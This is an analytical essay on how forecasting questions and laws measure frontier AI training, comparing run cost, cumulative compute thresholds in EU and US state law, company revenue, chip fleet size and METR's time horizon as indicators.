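For larger sums, question creators on Manifold have asked about clusters. In *$100B AI training cluster before 2029*, 45 bettors put the chance at 83%. The creator based the question on a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The cluster must contain $100 billion of computers and data centre equipment after depreciation. Its machines must be networked and training one model, but they need not synchronise at every step, so a developer using one of the low-traffic methods across several sites could qualify.

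An 83% chance of a $100 billion cluster implies much less about the cost of a run, because a 100-day run on the whole cluster would cost about $7 billion if its price were spread over four years, as in the earlier example of a $10 billion cluster. In the Manifold market *$1T AI training cluster before 2031*, someone asked whether all of Google's own chips would count if used for distributed training. The creator said yes in principle, as long as they were networked and training one model. The questioner accepted this but was not sure that anyone would get accurate accounts from Google in 2030.

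### When there is nothing to estimate

Most of these questions depend on Epoch AI, either because they name it as the source or because nobody else publishes comparable figures for many models. Charts published elsewhere are rarely independent checks. Poleg's chart uses Epoch's database, and Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* uses the same amortised definition of cost.

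Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025) explains the limits of Epoch's data. The database contains only publicly known models, and Epoch often adds them some time after training. The database had a compute estimate for 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023. Epoch found that including the other 26 would make little difference to its projection of how many models pass a threshold. But one missing model can change the answer to a question about the single largest run.

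That paper also counts a base model and the models post-trained from it as one model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are a single entry under this rule because R1 is V3 with more training. Epoch chose the rule to avoid counting many variants that are hard to track. If an administrator applied it to OpenAI's large RL run for later versions of Astra, that run would not count as a separate event, whatever it cost.

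Epoch thinks that the public will probably know about the largest models of any period. But a model can be famous and still impossible to price. If the rules say that the highest published estimate wins, the record stays at $500 million until a developer reveals enough about a more expensive run. A forecaster then has to predict two things:

> chance of "yes" = chance that the run happens × chance that qualifying evidence appears in time

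A forecaster who is 80% sure that a developer will spend a billion dollars on a run, and who sees a 40% chance of adequate evidence if it does, should answer 32%. Readers will probably take 32% to mean that the forecaster doubts the run will happen, when the low number mostly reflects the developer's secrecy. Multiplying the two probabilities also ignores the chance that a mistaken estimate settles the question as "yes".

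Late evidence is also a problem for any question about the "first" run past a threshold. Poleg notes that the record in the chart can change as Epoch adds estimates for older models. An administrator who has named one model as the first could learn a year later that another company passed the threshold earlier.

### A ten-billion-dollar question, redrafted

A question about the second milestone can avoid most of these faults. The version below asks whether any run reaches the threshold by a certain date, so nobody has to establish which run reached it first.

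A forecasting question about the largest run could be worded, "Will any developer release, on or before 31 December 2028, a model whose final training run cost at least $10 billion?" The cost includes all pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that shaped the released weights, at every site, as well as the chip time spent writing and grading the training data. It excludes experiments, tests, safety monitoring, staff, data purchases and the training of any separate teacher model. Only work that the released weights descend from counts, so discarded attempts and pauses are left out. Work shared by several models counts once, towards the first one released, or towards the most expensive if they came out on the same day. The cost is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by the average rental price of that type of chip, on a one-year contract, over the twelve months before release. That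 price comes from an index listed with the question and is not adjusted for inflation. The evidence is the developer's published GPU-hours, or its chip count and running time together. Failing that, it is Epoch AI's central estimate, converted to the same rental price, if Epoch grades it "confident" or "likely". A bare statement that a model "cost" some amount is ignored. Evidence is accepted until 30 June 2030, but the question is settled as of the model's release date, and later forecasts are not scored. If a model might qualify but neither kind of evidence exists by 30 June 2030, three people appointed when the question opens each give a probability that it cost $10 billion or more, and the question is settled at the middle one of the three.

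The deadline is based on Epoch AI's trend, in which the cost of the largest run grows 2.4-fold a year. Starting from Grok 4's $500 million, that cost would reach $10 billion around December 2028, so neither yes nor no is an obvious answer. Rental estimates have averaged about twice the amortised ones, which would make the date nine or ten months earlier.

Rental prices overstate what a developer pays for chips it owns, but they are available even for Google's chips, which Google rents out but does not ordinarily sell. They can also jump, as they did in 2026. Averaging the prices over the year before a model's release reduces the effect of short spikes, and an outsider can do it without knowing when the training run began.

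Rule 2 settles the GPT-5 example from Manifold. If OpenAI abandons a billion-dollar attempt and starts again with new weights, only the second attempt counts. If it continues from a saved copy of the weights, the work up to that copy counts too. Under this rule, a line of models can also pass the threshold through small updates without producing a "yes", as in the earlier example of a $600 million base run and three $150 million updates. Forecasting that total requires a separate question.

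Forecasts can still be scored when the answer is a probability. If the panel settles on 70%, each forecast gets 70% of its score for "yes" plus 30% of its score for "no". This is better than annulling the question when a developer stays silent, because annulling would discard the forecasts in the cases that are hardest to predict.

Applying the same rules to past runs, with the threshold lowered to $1 billion, shows where they would still struggle.

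| Run | Available evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's inputs give $130 million to $1.2 billion, with a middle value of about $390 million | Below the threshold |
| Grok 4 | Epoch AI estimates 246 million GPU-hours, or about $490 million at $2 an hour | Below the threshold unless rents exceed about $4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI has given a minimum chip count but no running time | Panel |
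| OpenAI's large RL run of August 2026 | No chip count, duration or cost | Panel, once OpenAI releases a model from it |

The first two results depend on Epoch grading its estimates at least "likely". An estimate with that grade can be off by a factor of ten in either direction, so the administrator of the $10 billion question could settle it as "yes" for a run that cost $2 billion. Requiring the "confident" grade would reduce this risk and send more cases to the panel.

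The panel would have little evidence to use for a model like Astra. It could check company spending, since a run can't cost more than its developer spent on compute while it lasted. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists estimates from November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and Anthropic's reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. As budgets grow, this limit, which once ruled out a $10 billion run, will soon rule out very little.

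No wording can settle how to count chips that generate RL attempts at night and serve customers by day, unless the developer publishes its records. The redraft also leaves out a model that a company trains for $10 billion and uses only internally, for example to write training data for smaller products. Including such models would bring the question closer to what people want to know about spending, but the administrator would then have to rule on runs that no outsider can confirm took place.

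## What forecasters and lawmakers count instead

Even a carefully worded question about the cost of a training run depends on records that developers keep private. Lawmakers have the same problem when deciding which models a law should cover, so they have mostly settled on the computation that went into a model and the revenue of the company that made it. Analysts track the size of a company's chip fleet and its yearly spending on compute, and some forecasters look at models' capabilities and revenue.

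### Cumulative compute in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties, including safety testing and incident reporting, on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Regulators presume that a model poses this risk if its cumulative compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The leading models are now far above that threshold. A rough estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, about 140 times the threshold.

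According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the compute threshold or the company learns that it will. The company can then argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

In its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission generally expects companies to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, but it allows several exceptions.

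| Companies must count | Companies may leave out |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other work that updates the weights | Tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| Writing synthetic data that the public cannot get, including samples the company throws away | Writing synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training of any existing weights that the company merges into the model or starts from | Training of a teacher model used for distillation |
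| | Training of reward models, which score attempts during RL |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. The same reasoning would presumably cover attempts that a developer generates and discards during RL. An outsider who knew only the size of the final dataset would underestimate the compute that legally counts.

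The exception for teacher models is large. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with contributors from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, gives Meta's Llama 4 as an example. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from Behemoth, so under the Commission's rule it could leave Behemoth's training out of the smaller models' compute totals.

Companies can estimate a model's training compute from their chips or from the model's design, much as outside analysts do. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so a model with a reported total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, could have used about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it. Operations count equally whether they use eight-bit or 16-bit numbers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends the same rule in *Measuring Training Compute*. A developer can therefore cut its bill by switching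 to eight-bit arithmetic without changing the count, so a threshold in FLOP is steadier than one in dollars.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on legal duties as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A few years ago almost no fine-tuning would have come close. A company that post-trained a rival's model as heavily as Cursor did for Composer 1.5 would probably exceed that threshold.

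The Commission has already raised one of its thresholds. In a working paper from earlier in 2025, it proposed treating a model as general-purpose above 10^22 FLOP, but it set the threshold at 10^23 in the final guidelines, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. The Commission based the final figure on eight models with roughly a billion weights, whose training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission expects to revise its list of exceptions as technology changes. The 10^25 threshold is in the Act, but the Commission must adjust it when necessary.

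Regulators can see much more than forecasters. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from companies and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But it must protect their trade secrets, so a notification does not necessarily give the public a FLOP count. Even regulators may struggle to check what companies tell them. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs.

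### Cumulative compute in California

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Unlike the European rules, this definition does not mention synthetic data.

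The omission could decide whether the law covers a model. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 1 × 10^25 for RL and 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data. The synthetic data then takes a quarter as much compute as pretraining, about the ratio Epoch AI estimates for Microsoft's phi-4, which it calls an extreme case. Under the European rules, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. If California does not count synthetic data, its total is 9 × 10^25, just short of the state's threshold.

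The definition is also hard to apply when two companies share the work. Suppose one company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it, and another adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of RL. The resulting model's total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so it appears to be a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who trained such a model and used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. On a literal reading, neither company meets that definition, so the model would have no developer with duties under the law. A court or regulator might read the text differently.

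The words "intends to use" also help because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough run, so it can know its legal position before the run's final cost is settled. Forecasters usually learn about a run months after it ends, if at all.

California also expects its definitions to go out of date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The last criterion is the hardest for a forecasting question about the cost of a run to meet.

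### How well a compute total tracks capability

When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute, so total training compute was a reasonable guide to a model's ability. Epoch AI and its co-writers give several reasons why this no longer holds.

A FLOP of RL can add much more ability than a FLOP of pretraining. Epoch compares GPT-4o with o1-high, OpenAI's first full reasoning model on its highest setting. Scores rose from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1-high on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark. Epoch thinks the additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. However, OpenAI may not have built o1 from GPT-4o, and some of the gain came from letting the model reason longer before answering. DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides clearer evidence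 because DeepSeek published more about it. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during RL, which used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

Tools improve a model's abilities without any further training. A model that can run code or search the web does better than the same model without these tools, as Epoch found for OpenAI's o3. A law based on training compute treats the two versions as one model.

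Such laws cover Google, so its staff have an interest in how the laws develop. However, the group does not argue for abandoning compute thresholds. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the unit is the same for every company. The group suggests using the total to decide which models deserve scrutiny, not to predict what they can do. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) similarly proposes that regulators use compute as a first filter and then rely on tests and risk assessments. This is only limited support for using compute in forecasts of capability, which need the total to rank models correctly and not just to flag the ones that deserve scrutiny.

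The number of models above a compute threshold is easier to forecast than the date of a record run, because one secret model makes little difference to the count. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's earlier projection implies a little over 100 models above 10^26 at the start of 2029, which is within the paper's range for that threshold.

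### Company revenue

Legislators had tried to use the dollar cost of a run. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that never became law, would have covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated that cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, according to the California Assembly Privacy Committee. New York did pass a similar test.

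The earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), has the most exact legal definition of a training run's cost in this debate. It defines "compute cost" as the cost of the compute used in the final training run, at average published US cloud prices when training starts, as the developer "reasonably" assesses them. To count as a frontier model, a model had to use more than 10^26 operations and have a compute cost of more than $100 million. The earlier text also covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million.

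Lawmakers thus specified which prices to use, which forecasting questions about the milestone often failed to do. Fixing the price at the start of training also lets a developer know whether a run would cross the threshold before it spends the money. But the threshold would have weakened as chips improved. On H800 chips at a utilisation of 0.25 and $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $225 million, so the compute test would have been the harder one to meet. At the price per FLOP assumed earlier for Astra, the same run costs about $35 million to $70 million, and a developer would need roughly 1.5 to 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP to spend $100 million.

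RAISE also defined a "large developer" as a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Any company that had trained an ordinary frontier model already met the spending requirement, since that model alone cost more than $100 million. The requirement mattered for companies that only distilled other companies' models. If each distilled model cost $20 million, the company would have become a large developer with its sixth.

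Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she criticised broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The quoted passage does not mention the dollar test, so it is not evidence that she objected to using dollars as the measure. She signed the amendments, which align the law with California's, on 27 March 2026.

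The final text from the New York State Senate repeals the original article and drops both the $100 million test and the rule on distilled models. It defines a frontier model as any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and RL. The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

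| | Earlier RAISE text | Final RAISE text |
|---|---|---|
| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations, with later fine-tuning and RL included |
| Cost test for a model | More than $100 million for the final training run | None |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | No separate rule |
| Company test | More than $100 million in total on training frontier models | More than $500 million in revenue the year before |

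Illinois adopted almost the same definitions in SB 315, with thresholds that the law firm Latham & Watkins calls "materially identical" to those in California and New York (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). All three states therefore reserve most duties for companies that exceed both thresholds. In California, a company that exceeds only the compute threshold still has to publish a short transparency report, according to the California Assembly Privacy Committee's analysis of SB 53. Illinois adds yearly independent audits for large frontier developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

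Revenue is much easier to check than the cost of a run. Accountants audit it, listed companies publish it, and it does not depend on how a company trains its models. But it has little to do with risk. A well-funded start-up could train one of the world's most capable models before selling anything, and the heavier duties would not apply to it. A large company can also meet the revenue threshold through businesses unrelated to AI.

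The test also lags by up to a year. A company that earned $400 million one year and $4 billion the next, about Anthropic's growth rate in 2025, would not count as a large frontier developer until the start of the third year. California's legislature recognised a related gap, finding in the text of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

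### Annual compute budgets and fleet size

Analysts increasingly look at a developer's total compute to judge how much it can do. Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Users explorer in September 2026 to estimate this total for five developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The explorer expresses each developer's compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could theoretically perform as many eight-bit operations per second.

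The best evidence is for OpenAI, which has disclosed its electrical capacity at the end of three successive years.

| End of year | Power capacity | Epoch AI's estimate of H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1,743,000 |

To convert power capacity into a number of chips, Epoch assumes that OpenAI bought new chips in the same mix that Nvidia was selling, with a delay of about three months for installation. In an example from the *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026), OpenAI adds 100 megawatts of capacity in a year. If H100s accounted for 60% of the power needed by the chips Nvidia sold that year and older A100s for 40%, Epoch would assign OpenAI 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 megawatts of A100s. It then divides each amount by the power that one chip and its share of the server need.

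The mix of chips matters because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the other equipment, and a GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as about 2.5 H100s. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could run about 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch's estimate lies between these two figures, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

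Epoch is mainly unsure what OpenAI's figures cover, though it gives a 90% chance that they cover only the computing equipment. If they also cover cooling and other overheads, the fleet could be as small as about a million H100s. Rounding also makes growth in the early years uncertain. A reported 0.2 gigawatts could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so growth in 2024 was somewhere between about 2.2-fold and 4.3-fold.

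Epoch checked its estimates from power against OpenAI's reported cloud bills of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, which it converted to chips at the rental prices of the time. This gave 506,000 H100s for the end of 2024, about 30% more than the power method, and 1.64 million for the end of 2025, within 6% of it. Such close agreement between two independent methods is much better evidence than outsiders have for the cost of most training runs.

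The evidence for the other developers is weaker. Epoch's estimate for Anthropic, 1.19 million H100s, relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That figure may be biased, because the two companies compete. The memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's reported compute bill for 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Epoch's interval for Google DeepMind is wide, from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100s, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips among the laboratory, cloud customers and products such as advertising.

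None of these figures measures training alone. Developers also use their fleets to answer users' questions, and they can move chips between the two jobs. If development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute in 2024, as Epoch's figures of $5 billion out of $6.8 billion suggest, and half in 2025, OpenAI had roughly 285,000 H100 equivalents for development at the end of 2024 and 870,000 a year later. Its development compute would then have grown about threefold in 2025, while its whole fleet grew 4.5-fold.

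A forecaster who treated the whole fleet as training capacity would overestimate the biggest run by even more. In 100 days, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have supplied 17 times the H100-hours used to train Grok 4. If half the fleet were serving users, the maximum would fall to about eight times. The actual run would be much smaller still, because final runs use a minority of development compute.

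It is also unclear which computing counts as part of a company's fleet. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own chips for their customers. Epoch includes this computing for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for it, but leaves it out for OpenAI. Including or excluding it could change either company's total by 10 to 25%.

Brockman testified that OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. That figure includes compute for serving users and is about three times what the company spent in 2025. OpenAI internally forecasts a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, capacity would be growing about 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly threefold in 2024 and 2025.

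Spending, computing power and electrical power can grow at different rates. When chip rents rise, as they did in 2026, a dollar budget grows faster than the fleet it pays for. When new chips are more efficient, computing power grows faster than electrical power, which is why OpenAI's 2025 increase was 3.2-fold in gigawatts and 4.5-fold in H100 equivalents. A forecaster should name the unit, but any of these units remains useful after a shift from pretraining to RL or from one long run to many small updates, because the fleet does the work in either case.

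### Time horizon, coding uplift and revenue as forecasting anchors

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI systems will be able to take over AI research, bases its timelines on the results of training instead of the resources used. It looks at AI companies' revenue, how much AI speeds up programmers, and a measure called the time horizon.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes the time horizon. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and find out how long skilled people take to do each one. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve to the results:

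> chance of success = σ(slope × (log of the time horizon − log of the task's length))

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the capability index, and the time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If a model has a four-hour horizon and the slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length, it would complete about 77% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not the time it spends on them, which may be minutes.

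METR considers its longest measurements unreliable, and the formula shows how easily they can go wrong. Suppose the longest tasks in a test take a person eight hours, and a model completes eight out of ten of them. With the same slope, the curve puts the model's horizon at about 40 hours. One more success would raise the estimate to about 100 hours, although nobody has tested the model on a task longer than eight hours. Once models pass most of the longest tasks, the horizon depends on extrapolation and on luck with a few tasks.

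The time horizon also depends on how METR measures it. The model with a four-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 48 minutes if METR required 80%. A new set of tasks can also change every model's result. Still, the time horizon has a clear advantage over the cost of a run, because METR can test a released model without knowing how its developer trained it.

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up people who write software. An uplift of two means they finish the same work in half the time. Uplift is closer to what the AI Futures Project wants to forecast, because faster programming could speed up AI research, which could produce better models.

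The uplift from AI is hard to measure because someone has to know how long the work would have taken without it. Developers have the data, but they have a reason to report impressive numbers. Uplift also differs from the share of code that AI writes. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but if programmers spend much of the time they save on planning and checking its work, the uplift could still be small.

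Even a large speedup in coding may have a modest effect on research as a whole. Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's week and AI makes it five times faster. The same work then takes 68% of a week, 8% for coding and 60% for everything else, so the researcher is about 1.5 times as fast overall. A forecast that applied the coding figure to all research would overstate the speedup by a factor of more than three.

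Revenue shows how much customers will pay for what models can do. It is observable for many companies and reflects many abilities that no single test covers. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue, the yearly total implied by its latest sales, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. Epoch AI calculates that tripling every quarter would mean growing about 80-fold a year, which it considers almost certainly unsustainable. Extrapolating from that quarter would have given absurd results within a year or two.

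Accounting rules can also change revenue even if the models stay the same. When a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of sales through Microsoft. So $1 billion of sales through a cloud company would have added $1 billion to Anthropic's revenue but $200 million to OpenAI's. OpenAI stopped receiving a share from the models Microsoft hosts after the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. Revenue also depends on prices, competition and how many chips a company can spare for customers, all of which can change while capability stays the same.

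The AI Futures Project may prefer its anchors to the cost of a run because it thinks the milestone is a poor guide, or simply because it wants measures closer to the event it forecasts. Its choice of anchors alone doesn't show which. At least one participant in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a reason for doubting the single-run measure, and Epoch AI and its co-writers criticised compute totals, though only as a tool of regulation. Amodei later used dollars per year, but he was discussing how much capacity to reserve, which is naturally an annual figure, so this isn't evidence that he had given up on the milestone.

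### How the measures compare

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections. "Outsiders" means people without access to a developer's records or a regulator's powers.

| Measure | Can outsiders observe it? | Does it survive a change of training method? | Does it track capability? | How easily can someone redefine it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest single run | Rarely, and estimates can differ several-fold | Poorly, because RL and later updates blur where a run ends | Well only while methods stay the same | Very easily, through the price basis or the definition of a run |
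| Cumulative compute of a model | Sometimes, by estimate | Partly, since teacher and reward models can fall outside the count | Moderately, and less well as RL grows | Fairly easily, by changing which phases count |
| Company revenue | Usually, for listed companies | Yes | Weakly | With some difficulty, mostly through accounting rules |
| Annual compute spending | Often, through filings and press reports | Yes | Loosely, because it includes serving users | Fairly easily, by including or excluding cloud partners' chips |
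| Fleet size or power capacity | Often, though the error can be 30% or more | Yes | Loosely, for the same reason as spending | Fairly easily, by changing the unit or the boundary of the fleet |
| METR's time horizon | Yes, for models that METR can test | Yes | Directly on the tasks tested, until models outgrow them | Fairly easily, by changing the tasks or the required success rate |
| Coding uplift | Rarely | Yes | Directly, but only for programming | Very easily, by changing the comparison or the kind of work |
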